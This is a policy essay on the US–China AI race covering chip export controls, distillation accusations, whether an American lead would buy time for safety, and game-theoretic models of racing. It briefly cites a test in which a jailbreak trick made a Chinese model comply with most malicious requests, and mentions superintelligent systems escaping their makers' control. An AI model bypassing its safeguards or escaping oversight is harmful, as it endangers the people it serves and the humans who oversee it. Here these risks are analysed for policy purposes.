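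The disagreement continued into the winter. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reported that a successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a proprietary American model within 93 days but trailed the best closed models by 11 to 12 points on the Artificial Analysis index. A week earlier, Ahmed's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) had warned that Chinese models could end up as much as nine months behind. Both findings can hold, because a Chinese company can match one American model quickly while the best American models move further ahead.

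### Unreleased models

All these comparisons use models that outsiders can test. According to scaling01, Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, almost five months before K3 appeared. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April but did not release it generally. K3 fell far short of scaling01's estimate of Mythos Preview's ability. scaling01 extended the trend in Chinese models and expected one to match Mythos Preview in March 2027, eleven months after the announcement. This forecast measures how long Chinese developers will take to match a given American model, whereas the usual estimates measure how long ago an American model reached the level of a given Chinese one. The two methods give the same answer only if both countries improve at the same steady rate.

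American policy also affects release dates. Fortune reported that the government temporarily put export controls on Mythos and Fable in 2026 and asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6. Each delay narrows the gap between released American and Chinese models without making any Chinese model better. Chinese companies may also have unreleased models. *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) says China is moving towards keeping its most capable models closed and limiting them to approved users, which would make the true gap even harder for outsiders to measure.

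### Use

Chinese models have gained customers faster than they have improved. According to Huxiu, American models had 76 percent of the traffic in September 2025 on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to models from many companies. A year later Chinese models were processing about three times as many tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write) as American ones, at 61.2 trillion a week. MacCarthy cites a lower estimate from July that Chinese open models had more than a third of business use through the service. American companies using Chinese models include Airbnb, DoorDash and Cursor, which makes a coding tool.

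Price is probably a large part of the reason. AISI estimated that one long hacking test cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. OpenRouter's users can switch models easily, so they are likely to care more about price than most customers do. Its figures also leave out people who use ChatGPT or buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. Token counts favour models that need more words to reach an answer, and scaling01 found that K3 uses more than its American rivals.

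Traffic to Chinese models does not show that China has plenty of chips. CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 on Nvidia chips, and an American company that adopts an open Chinese model may be using only American computing power.

### How China stayed close with so few chips

Even if computing power is the most critical input, a country that makes 2 to 4 percent as much of it as its rival will not necessarily fall years behind, because training one model takes only a small part of a country's supply. Epoch AI estimates, speculatively, that training Grok 4, a large American model from 2025, took 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ a second in a number format common in training. At 40 percent of their theoretical speed, the chips Huawei makes in 2026 could together perform that many operations in under three weeks. In practice, they could not work as one machine, and many have memory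 too slow for the job. Still, the shortage probably affects how many experiments a developer can run and how many customers it can serve more than its ability to train a single strong model.

Chinese developers have also needed less computing power for each model. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, took about 4.2 × 10²⁴ operations to train, less than a hundredth of the estimate for Grok 4. It scored 145 on Epoch AI's index, and Grok 4 scored 147. Grok 4 may have used unusually large amounts of computing for its score, but GPT-5, which scored 150, also took roughly sixteen times as much as Kimi K2 Thinking. Good engineering could explain the difference. Developers who follow also need less computing than those who lead, because they already know which methods work. K3 is weaker evidence that Chinese developers need less computing, because it is a very large model, with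 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

Distillation is the most disputed explanation. A developer can train a weaker model on a stronger model's answers, or use the stronger model to grade the weaker one's work. On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models. Huxiu names them as DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu. The next day, China's Foreign Ministry said the country's AI came from scientific self-reliance and told the United States to stop making groundless accusations. The Commerce Ministry had already accused the United States of double standards after Treasury Secretary Bessent raised the idea of sanctions earlier in the summer, as Xiao (2026) recounts in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*.

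Distillation is common, and it isn't illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. Observers outside both governments partly credit it for China's progress. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi called the model "somewhat distilled". scaling01 attributes at least some of the Chinese gains to distillation, but also suggests that catching up is easier than leading and that Chinese developers may have trained their models to do well on well-known tests.

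The public evidence does not settle how much distillation contributed. Anthropic says it has traced distillation campaigns to Chinese laboratories several times, but it has a commercial interest in stopping them, and its essay about 2028 asks for both tighter export controls and action against distillation. The Decoder suggested that distillation might explain K3's weakness in the hacking tests. A model trained on another's answers could well do better on common tasks than on rare and difficult ones, but so could a model whose developer had prepared it for popular tests. scaling01 noticed that Chinese models began improving faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index between August and October 2025, and considered distillation as a cause, but didn't think the change was good evidence for it. Distillation from Fable 5 can explain little of K3's performance, since the public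 had access to Fable 5 for only 37 days before K3 came out, though older American models could have contributed more.

Foreign chips, whether bought, rented or smuggled, also matter. Domestic chips seem to have contributed less to training. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Huawei's chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei engineers, and went back to Nvidia.

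### China without the controls

Nobody can observe how China would have progressed without the controls, so it is hard to know how much they slowed the country. Epoch AI's comparison of US and Chinese models starts in 2023, after the first broad controls of October 2022, so it provides no baseline from before them. A steady gap of around seven months since then could mean that the controls had little effect, or that China would have caught up without them.

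The Stanford index puts private investment in American AI at $285.9 billion, well ahead of China's, so Chinese companies might have bought fewer chips than American ones even without the controls. But McGuire points out that Chinese companies and leaders have repeatedly called the controls the biggest constraint on their AI development. They have a reason to exaggerate, because they want the controls lifted, but the licence applications for 3.4 million chips suggest real demand. The controls have probably deprived China of a good deal of computing power. It is much less certain how many months of model progress China has lost as a result. McGuire forecasts that tighter controls could widen the American lead to eighteen or twenty-four months, but gives no calculation.

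The restrictions may also not have had their full effect yet. Chinese companies spent the first years of the controls using up stockpiles and renting chips abroad. The memory stockpile is running out and the rental rule has been in force since November, so 2027 should be a better test of the restrictions than any year so far.

Critics argue that the controls will defeat themselves by making China self-sufficient. If Chinese companies can't buy from Nvidia, they buy from Huawei, which can spend the money on better chips. Huawei expected its revenue from AI chips to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to about $12 billion in 2026 (Tom's Hardware, 2026). Experts at Brookings, an American think tank, said in June 2026 that Chinese policymakers now have reason to commit fully to a domestic supply chain and to cheaper, more efficient computing. Software may matter even more than revenue. Nvidia's programming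 tools improved partly because leading AI companies kept finding faults in them, and Epoch AI thinks Chinese developers could now do the same for Huawei's tools.

This is a good argument against banning the sale of finished chips, because a ban gives Huawei customers it might not otherwise have. It is weaker against the controls on chipmaking tools and memory, which limit what Huawei can make for those customers. China was also pursuing self-reliance in chips before the controls, and it restricted imports of the H200 even after Washington allowed them. Epoch AI expects SMIC to lag behind the most advanced factories until at least the end of the decade. In an optimistic case for Chinese memory production, Huawei would make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030. That would be at least thirteen times its output in 2026, but only 12 to 18 percent of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to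 make in 2028.

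## Whether a larger American lead makes AI safer or a deal more likely

Most arguments for containment concern military and economic power, but some of its supporters also defend it as a safety policy, for two reasons. A country that is a year ahead can stop for several months to make its systems safer and still be in front when it resumes. A large lead might also make a deal easier to get, because a rival with no hope of catching up may prefer limits on both countries to unlimited American progress. A large lead alone would not guarantee either result. Americans would have to use it to work on safety, and Chinese leaders would have to respond by agreeing to limits.

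### How a lead could buy time

The fullest version of the time argument is Anthropic's essay *2028* (2026), published on 14 May, the day Trump and Xi met in Beijing. It describes two possible futures. In one, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead by 2028, which gives democracies "breathing room" to set rules for AI. In the other, Chinese developers are only a few months behind, so companies in both countries rush out new models without proper testing, and governments put off regulation for fear of falling behind.

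Anthropic also thinks it matters who leads, because Chinese developers take fewer precautions. It reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results as of 2025. In tests by CAISI, DeepSeek's R1-0528 model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to bypass safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American models. Anthropic would profit from weaker Chinese competition, so its forecasts deserve some caution, but the DeepSeek results come from a government office. Chinese practice may be improving. According to a September 2026 column in Jewish World Review, five of ten leading Chinese developers had reported safety results with a release in the past year.

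A country with a twelve-month lead in AI could stop development for twelve months, or work at half speed for twenty-four, before a rival moving at a constant pace caught up. In practice it would have less time, because the rival can learn from the leader's published models or steal unpublished ones. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) cites a five-level scale of computer security on which only the top level would keep out the most capable states. AI companies were then generally at level two or three. If China stole an American model, years of chip controls might gain the United States very little time.

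Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also use a simple model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith to explain what the time would be for. A developer's safety range is the most capable system it can handle safely, and its capability frontier is the most capable system it has built. The developer is safe as long as the range stays ahead of the frontier. Tests can show that the frontier is about to pass the range, but this helps only if the developer can then stop. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of models before the next one replaces it.

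Supporters of fast development reply that safety researchers need powerful models to study, so slowing development would slow safety work too. This is a reasonable objection to stopping early, but it applies less to building a very capable model and then pausing to study it, which a long lead would allow a country to do.

Anthropic has used a lead in roughly this way once. In April 2026 it withheld Mythos Preview from the public and gave selected organisations access so they could find and repair flaws in their own software. Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs that month than in all of 2025. By July the programme covered 150 organisations in 15 countries, according to MacCarthy and Schonander. If a Chinese company had published an equally capable open model in April, attackers could have looked for the same flaws at the same time. But Anthropic was delaying a release, which is a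 smaller sacrifice than delaying development, and it waited only until 9 June to release Fable 5, a version with safeguards.

### Whether Americans would use the time

The time argument rests on the unstated assumption that the leader would use its lead to be more cautious. McGuire's account of the Biden administration's thinking includes no such plan. In a podcast debate with Sebastian Mallaby, a journalist and colleague at the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire said that the aim was to build as large a lead as possible and that a larger lead was always better than a smaller one (Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*). On that view, the United States would never be far enough ahead to start slowing down.

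American companies also compete with one another. The two American models that ranked above Kimi K3 in July came out about a month apart. If Anthropic stopped for a year, OpenAI would pass it within weeks, however far behind China was. The chip controls don't reduce this competition and may slightly intensify it. McGuire points out that American developers are short of computing power, so some of the chips Nvidia doesn't sell to China will help them move faster.

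OpenAI's chief scientist has called for "voluntary slowdowns" until companies agree on common safety standards, according to the column in Jewish World Review. Anthropic said in June that slower development would probably be good, but that a pause would be extremely hard to enforce. A lead over China would help, because the US government could impose the same limit on all American companies without letting China pull ahead. The time argument is therefore strongest if the government is willing to regulate.

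Politicians and companies have often used China as a reason not to regulate AI. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, quotes OpenAI's warning to the American government about a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, but it did not become law. Supporters argued that without the ban the United States would lose to China. American models were about seven months ahead at the time, but people still used China as an argument against regulation. A lead of two years might weaken the argument, but companies that dislike regulation would still have a reason to make it.

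Abiri argues that the sacrifice depends on three false assumptions. One is that moving faster gives a country a durable lead. Against this, Abiri cites a fall in the performance gap between American and Chinese models from 9 percent to 2 percent in thirteen months. These percentages come from Stanford's AI Index and, like its 2026 figure, depend on where the rating scale starts. Epoch AI's average lag of seven months over three years suggests that a country can keep its lead even when no single model stays ahead for long.

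Abiri also argues that regulation does not slow innovation much, relying heavily on studies of environmental law. Those studies found that strict rules generally had small effects on competitiveness and sometimes led companies to invent cleaner technology. Rules on testing and disclosure for AI might work similarly. A rule that stops a company from training a larger model is different, because it is meant to slow the company down.

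The remaining assumption is that a lead gained without safeguards makes a country more secure. Abiri answers that deregulation would expose every country to cyberattacks and disinformation, then to biological weapons made with AI's help, and eventually to systems that nobody can control. This is the strongest part of the case, since most of these dangers don't depend on who is ahead. But it is an argument against deregulation, not chip controls, because a government could deny chips to China and still regulate its own companies. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, object more directly that export controls can't stop frontier AI from spreading, and they too recommend better regulation at home.

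Events in 2026 suggest that rivalry doesn't always prevent regulation. On 12 June the Trump administration used export controls to restrict foreign access to Mythos and Fable, and Anthropic took them offline. ChinaTalk, a policy podcast, described this as a "let it rip" administration turning to mandatory AI regulation overnight. According to *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026), China has introduced the world's most detailed AI rules over the past four years, including compulsory registration and testing of models, without dramatically slowing innovation. The early rules mainly controlled online information, so they are weak evidence of how limits on frontier training would affect innovation. The size of the American lead doesn't seem to have decided either case, since China regulated while it was behind and the United States acted when a particular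 model alarmed it.

### McGuire's case for maximum pressure

The leverage argument begins with China's present interests. McGuire believes that Chinese leaders will accept no serious limit as long as they think they can catch up and don't fear punishment for cheating. McGuire sees three ways in which their calculation could change:

1. The United States could loosen its export controls and let China catch up. It would then have to hope that China kept its promises and did not use its stronger AI against American security.
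2. It could apply "maximum pressure", closing the loopholes in the controls to widen its lead.
3. It could keep its present policy and wait for a crisis to frighten Chinese leaders into cooperating.

McGuire chooses maximum pressure, which is meant to widen the American lead from eight months to eighteen or twenty-four. Chinese leaders would then see American AI as a profound threat and would give up more for an agreement that put even modest limits on American models. They would also be more likely to comply, for fear that the United States could use its superior AI to detect and punish cheating. McGuire does not expect the safety talks held in the meantime to change Chinese policy by themselves.

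Bessent made a milder version of the argument in May 2026. Domino Theory reported that he said he doubted the two governments would be having the same discussions if China were as far ahead as the United States was. That would support keeping a lead, but it doesn't show that tripling the lead would bring a better agreement.

Under the plan, China would negotiate to get limits on American AI. But the further ahead the United States is, the less it needs a deal and the more it gives up by accepting one. McGuire wants the United States to pursue the largest possible lead as a lasting policy. A president who had spent years building a two-year lead would face strong pressure not to bargain it away, and Chinese negotiators would know this.

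McGuire's argument about verification is also hard to follow. McGuire says that any agreement China made today would be impossible to verify, yet expects China to comply later because it would fear detection. Better AI might help American intelligence agencies find hidden data centres or unusual purchases, but McGuire doesn't explain how, or why an eighteen-month lead would be enough when an eight-month lead is not.

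The comparison with the Cuban Missile Crisis only partly fits the plan. McGuire says the crisis gave American and Soviet leaders a sense of responsibility for preventing catastrophe. But both governments had feared for their own survival, whereas a large American lead in AI would mainly frighten China.

### Why pressure might make China race

A country may have less reason to accept limits if its rival has shut it out. Paul Triolo, a technology analyst at the consultancy DGA Group, criticised Anthropic's essay for not explaining how safety cooperation would survive "sharper competitive denial". He also argued that describing Chinese progress as theft and authoritarian ambition would make technical talks harder. An agreement to stop at today's level would keep China as far behind as it was when it signed, and a permanent disadvantage of two years is harder to accept than one of a few months.

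Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) describe a more serious danger in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. They argue that a race exposes each country to three risks: a rival might win, the competition might start a war, or people might lose control of AI much more intelligent than they are. Countries that feared a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage have sometimes attacked first. McGuire wants Chinese leaders to fear American AI enough to negotiate, but the same fear could make them more willing to take military risks, particularly over Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made.

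Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that this would happen. Both countries have nuclear weapons, an attack on data centres might not work, and many leaders still regard superintelligence as science fiction. They think war would become more likely if one country's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. An eighteen-month lead could then be more frightening than it would be today.

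The events of 2026 don't support the strongest form of Triolo's objection. The two governments agreed on a channel for AI incidents in the same month that the United States made its accusations of distillation, and the November rule on rented computing power didn't stop the presidents from reaching an understanding on military decisions. So the controls haven't prevented narrow talks. They haven't produced a limit on frontier AI either, though McGuire could fairly answer that the United States hasn't yet tried maximum pressure.

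### Mallaby's case for working with China

Mallaby supported the chip controls when the Biden administration introduced them but changed position after seeing how well Chinese models performed. In the podcast debate, Mallaby argued that Washington had to choose in 2022 between trying to keep powerful AI from China and trying to keep it from terrorists and criminals. In Mallaby's view, the United States treated China as the enemy and so lost a partner it needed against terrorists and criminals.

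The alternative would follow the nuclear treaties of the Cold War, when the superpowers deterred each other but worked together to keep nuclear weapons from spreading. In an interview with The Wire China in May 2026, Mallaby proposed that both governments review models before release, somewhat as regulators review medicines, and stop developers from publishing the weights of dangerous models. Other countries would have to go along, because none of them can build advanced AI without American or Chinese technology.

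Mallaby called the chip controls "an act of aggression" and said that removing or loosening them to get such an agreement would be "a trade worth considering", since they had slowed China somewhat but had not kept it from powerful AI. Mallaby would not give them up unilaterally, though, and thought talks could begin while they were in force.

Some of Mallaby's evidence about Chinese attitudes is thin. It comes from about thirty conversations during an eight-day book tour, in which academics and executives raised AI safety without prompting. Mallaby's translator warned that the Communist Party had little interest in anything but accelerating. The conversations show that American officials were wrong if they thought nobody in China cared about AI safety, but they are not evidence of what the Chinese government would sign.

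McGuire replied that managing AI jointly with China would be "profoundly more risky" than a large American advantage. The Biden administration doubted that China would cooperate in good faith, partly because Chinese strategists regard arms control as a way for America to weaken its rivals. McGuire also rejected the idea that Washington had to choose between competing and cooperating. During the Cold War, the United States quietly cooperated with Moscow on devices that stop an unauthorised person from arming a nuclear weapon, while they opposed each other on nearly everything else.

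Events have supported McGuire on this point. The chip controls were still in force when Bessent said, after the Beijing summit in May, that the two governments would discuss how to keep AI models away from non-state groups. But Mallaby's plan would require China to do much more than hold discussions. Publishing open models has helped Chinese companies win customers around the world, and Beijing would probably want something valuable in return for restricting those models.

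### Trading chips for safety

*Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026) defines "chips for safety" as a deal in which the United States eases its export controls on advanced chips and China commits to stronger safety measures. Singer, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, says the United States rejected the idea in 2024 and should do so again. Singer argues that the two countries should talk only about extreme risks, starting with how to test for them, and thinks this is more promising than it was in 2024 because Chinese researchers have begun to take these risks seriously. For instance, Shanghai AI Lab has developed its own tests for extreme risks, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark found the results similar to his company's.

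Sheehan, a colleague of Singer's, gives the clearest reason for refusing the trade. Making advanced AI safe is a difficult, changing problem, and a government that worked on it only to get chips would do it badly. If Chinese officials want only chips, Sheehan says, the Americans should walk away. Sheehan instead proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country makes its own AI safer for its own reasons and shares some of its methods. For example, the countries might share a technique that made models 25 percent safer and only 2 percent more capable, which Sheehan thinks Americans would want even their adversaries to use. MacCarthy and Schonander take the same view and specifically oppose offering China better chips in exchange for restrictions on its open models.

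Sheehan's objection is convincing for research and testing, where results depend on effort and outsiders can't easily tell good work from bad. It applies less well to a promise that others can observe, such as a Chinese company's promise to keep the weights of a dangerous model private, which the company can fulfill even if it is reluctant.

A better objection to the trade may be that chips are hard to take back. China could break a safety promise after the chips arrived, and McGuire estimates that stopping further sales would take a few years to have its full effect. Rented computing power would be safer to offer, because an American cloud company can cut off a customer's access. Mallaby pointed out that this works only if the company knows who the customer is. The November rule now requires data centres to find out, so the United States could in principle offer licences for rented chips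 and withdraw them if China broke its promise. Neither government has publicly proposed this.

Those who favour some loosening of export controls on chips have different reasons. Mallaby would loosen them to get an agreement. Triolo worries that denying China chips damages the talks. A Brookings commentary defended looser controls because superintelligence did not seem close and American companies were losing the world's largest chip market. It assumed that AI progress had reached a plateau, which the models of 2026 have since proved wrong.

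The United States may also have less to offer in a deal than it thinks. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that chips are not a permanent chokepoint, because developers learn to do more with less hardware and smugglers evade the rules. Trump and Xi hardly discussed chip controls when they met in May, partly because Beijing felt less urgency about having them lifted, according to MLex's *Xi, Trump sidestep chip curbs while reviving AI security talks* (2026). Another Brookings commentary noted that no Chinese company had bought an H200 by then because Beijing objected to the purchases.

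Chinese companies want American chips, as their licence applications show, but their government seems unwilling to offer much in return for second-tier ones. It might offer more for Blackwell chips or chipmaking tools. But these would also do the most to help China catch up, so Washington has the strongest reasons to withhold them.

### The argument against racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum look beyond chips and ask whether it is ever in a country's interest to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as the most competent people at every kind of mental work. A country races if its main goal is to build AGI first, so it avoids slowing its own developers and tries to slow its rivals. The aim is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate every other country.

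They present the choice as a game between two countries, each of which can hold back or race. The numbers below show how good each outcome is for one country, and the game is the same for the other. The top row shows the game as supporters of racing see it, and each row below adds one part of the argument against their view.

| Stage of the argument | Both hold back | This country races alone | Both race | This country holds back alone |
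|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Adding the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Adding doubts about the prize | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Adding the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The top row is a prisoner's dilemma. A country does better by racing whether its rival holds back (4 rather than 3) or races (2 rather than 0), yet both countries prefer both holding back to both racing. The bottom row is a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt. A country should hold back if it expects its rival to hold back, and race if it doesn't.

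The dangers include loss of control, misuse and preventive war. A lead also may not let a country dominate others. AI may improve gradually, in which case the lead would have to be large, and rivals could steal the country's models or sabotage its data centres before then. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* also disputes that there is a finish line, and notes that the American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted only four years. Cooperation would add shared safety research and enforceable rules.

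Adding the dangers leaves the prisoner's dilemma intact, since racing against a racing rival still gives 1 instead of 0. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that racing stops being the dominant strategy once they add their doubts about the prize. This is true only of strict dominance, because in that row racing is never worse than holding back and is still better if the rival races. The game becomes a trust dilemma only in the final step, when the value of joint restraint rises from 3 to 5. That increase assumes that the two countries can cooperate effectively, and the likelihood of such cooperation is outside the paper's scope.

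Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also warn that only the order of the numbers matters, which limits what a government could learn from them. With the numbers in the bottom row, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that its rival will too. If the row read 5, 4, 3 and 0, the order would be the same, but that chance would have to exceed three in four. The order is also uncertain, since they acknowledge that human extinction could be worse than domination by a rival. If both countries racing were the worst outcome in the bottom row, a country should hold back whatever its rival did.

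They take no position on how to respond to a rival that is certain to race, because they don't think any rival is certain to. In 2025 they saw little government spending on frontier models, and researchers still moved freely between laboratories and countries. In October 2026 Rendall and colleagues, who include both of them, still judged that China did not appear bent on racing to superintelligence, but they fear that American racing could convince Chinese leaders that they have no alternative but to race.

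The United States could deny chips to China while restraining its own developers, so containment doesn't fit into either column. The longer American lead that resulted would make it less dangerous for the United States to hold back alone, because China would need more time to catch up. It would also make joint restraint less attractive to China, because an agreement would keep it further behind. McGuire's case depends on China also expecting to do worse in an open race. Nobody has shown which of these two effects on China would be larger.

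## Why each side is tempted to keep racing or to cheat

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's table only ranks the outcomes of a race, so it can't show how much worse a catastrophe must seem than losing to a rival before a government would rather hold back. A government that thinks the two are about equally bad will want to race, and to cheat on any agreement not to, while one that thinks a catastrophe would be many times worse may want to keep the agreement.

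### A worked example

This example uses illustrative numbers to show when a race is a prisoner's dilemma and when it is a trust dilemma. Two equally matched countries each decide whether to race for a very powerful AI or hold back. Winning is worth 1, losing is worth 0, and if both hold back, each gets 0.5. A catastrophe is worth −C to each country, so if C is 4, going from losing to catastrophe is four times as bad as going from winning to losing.

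The chance of a catastrophe is 15 percent if one country races and 20 percent if both do. A country that races alone wins unless there is a catastrophe. If both race and avoid one, each has an even chance of winning. On average, a country therefore gets:

- 0.5 if both hold back
- 0.85 − 0.15C if it races alone
- −0.15C if it holds back alone
- 0.4 − 0.2C if both race

| Cost of a catastrophe (C) | Both hold back | This country races alone | Both race | This country holds back alone |
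|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.20 | −0.15 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.25 | −0.40 | −0.60 |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.65 | −1.60 | −1.50 |

At C = 1, a country gets a higher payoff by racing, whether its rival holds back (0.70 rather than 0.50) or races (0.20 rather than −0.15). Both countries would still prefer joint restraint to a race, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. At C = 4, they face a trust dilemma, because a country that breaks a joint pause cuts its own payoff from 0.50 to 0.25, but holding back alone is still worse than joining a race. At C = 10, a country does better by holding back even if its rival races.

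By the same formulas, if the rival holds back, racing is the better choice when 0.85 − 0.15C is more than 0.5, which means C below about 2.3. If the rival races, racing is the better choice when 0.4 − 0.2C is more than −0.15C, which means C below 8. So racing is better whatever the rival does when C is below about 2.3, and holding back is when C is above 8. Between those values, each side does better by matching the other, so both racing and both holding back are stable outcomes.

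The upper threshold is so high because a racing rival already creates most of the danger. Joining in adds only five percentage points of risk and gives the country an even chance of the prize. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, assumes that a second racer adds no danger. In its model, being first is worth A, being second is worth B, and both countries lose c if either speeds up. A country that speeds up alone raises its chance of being first from one half to 1 − x, and so gains (0.5 − x)(A − B). If this gain is larger than c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, and if it is smaller they are in a trust dilemma. However large c is, restraint is never the better response to a racing rival, because one racer is enough to cause the whole loss.

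### Fear, trust and small breaches

Between the two thresholds, a country's choice depends on how much it trusts its rival. At C = 4, it should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 44 percent likely to do the same. The required likelihood is 71 percent at C = 3 and 15 percent at C = 6.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses the term "suicide region" for races that countries enter even though they expect to end up worse off. The C = 4 row shows such a race. Each country gets −0.40, which is worse than losing safely, but keeps racing because the other does. The paper concludes that voluntary pauses are unlikely to work because they don't change the payoffs. That is true of a prisoner's dilemma but too strong for a trust dilemma, where a pause can last under the same payoffs if each country is confident enough that the other will keep to it.

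At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor also paused. Hassabis answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes the exchange and models two firms that each suspect the other may be a type that never stops racing. In the model, if trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. If trust is intermediate, stopping at once and racing until disaster are both equilibria. If trust is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever.

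*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post by a philosophy teacher on the forum LessWrong, responds to the objection that losing to China would be so terrible that no amount of trust is enough for a deal. In the post's model, a joint pause is stable if the chance of doom is greater than 1/(1 + k), where k is how many times worse doom is than winning is good, both measured from a joint pause. If doom is 9 times worse, the chance must exceed 10 percent, and if it is 99 times worse, 1 percent. The formula correctly leaves out how bad it would be to lose, but it determines only whether the game is a trust dilemma. The worse it is to lose, the more confidence a country needs before it can safely hold back, so fear of losing can still wreck an agreement that both governments want.

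Most of these models give a country only two choices, to race or to hold back, but a government could also sign an agreement and cheat a little. Even a government that sincerely fears a catastrophe can be tempted by a breach it considers almost safe. Suppose a small secret project raised the government's chance of winning from 50 to 60 percent. At C = 4, the project would be worth the danger if its risk of catastrophe was below about 2 percent. At C = 10, where an open race makes no sense for anyone, it would still be worth the danger if the risk was below about 1 percent.

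### How rivals come to accept terrible risks

Much of this work builds on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has some level of skill and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, and the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI works as intended. If it does, the winner gets 1 and each other team gets 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between that team and the winner. If it doesn't, everyone gets 0.

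If the teams know one another's skill, the size of the lead determines how careful the leader can be. If the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety s, the runner-up must cut its own safety to s − Δ to overtake, and its average payoff is then also s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its average payoff is s(1 − e). The runner-up gives up when these payoffs are equal, at s = Δ/e. Between bitter enemies (e = 1), a team with a lead of 0.5 can keep its safety at 0.5. With a lead of 0.1, its safety falls to 0.1, and its AI causes a disaster nine times out of ten.

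In the model, disaster can also become more likely when teams know more about skill levels, a result that surprised its inventors. With two bitter enemies and skill that varies as widely as safety, the chance of disaster is 50 percent if nobody knows anyone's skill, including their own, and 67 percent if everyone knows everyone's skill. Halving the enmity lowers these figures to zero and 42 percent. The effect of knowing more isn't an argument against inspections, because the teams in the model learn how strong their rivals are but make no promises that an inspector could check.

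The risks are so extreme partly because bitter enemies consider losing as bad as a disaster, which makes C 0 in the worked example. An enmity of one half corresponds to a C of 1, which is still well within the range that produces a prisoner's dilemma.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) starts from the assumptions of people who want the United States to race. They assume that artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly every mental task, would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and care above all about their own survival. The paper argues that if these assumptions are true, racing is extremely dangerous. A rival might attack the project or steal the technology, as others have warned. A system strong enough to defeat a great power would also threaten its own makers if they lost control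 of it, and whoever did control it could overpower the rest of their own country.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the game is a trust dilemma. In their example, joint restraint is worth 10 to each country, racing alone is worth 2, racing each other is worth 1, and holding back alone is worth 0. With these numbers, a country should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will. But they chose the numbers to illustrate the game's structure and did not derive them from the dangers. The game is a trust dilemma only if the dangers outweigh what a country gains by racing alone, and in the C = 1 row a 15 percent risk of catastrophe does not outweigh that gain.

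Their paper contains a good example of the difficulty. Suppose American leaders see a 10 percent chance that their own superintelligence would escape control and threaten human survival, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if they don't. If they consider Chinese domination as bad as extinction, they will build it, because 10 percent is less than 20. But if extinction were more than about 2.3 times as bad as domination, and a Chinese system had the same 10 percent chance of escaping control, they would do better to hold back.

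### The leader, the follower and the close race

The worked example assumes equal countries, but the United States is ahead. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, allow for a gap between the two. Each country either races, with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe if it wins, or pauses to make its work completely safe. Pausing slows a country down but does not take it out of the competition, so if both pause, one of them still gets superintelligence first. The result depends on the gap, the cost of a catastrophe, how much more the winner gets than the loser, and how reliably the more capable country wins. Roussel and colleagues find four "strategic worlds":

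- Safe Harmony: both countries pause, because a catastrophe would be so costly that racing isn't worth it.
- Trust: both pause if they trust each other and race if they don't.
- Preemption: both race, and no other outcome is stable.
- Subversion: the leader pauses and the follower races.

The table below applies their formulas to a contest in which the winner takes everything and the more capable country usually wins. The harm from a catastrophe is on the same scale as in the worked example.

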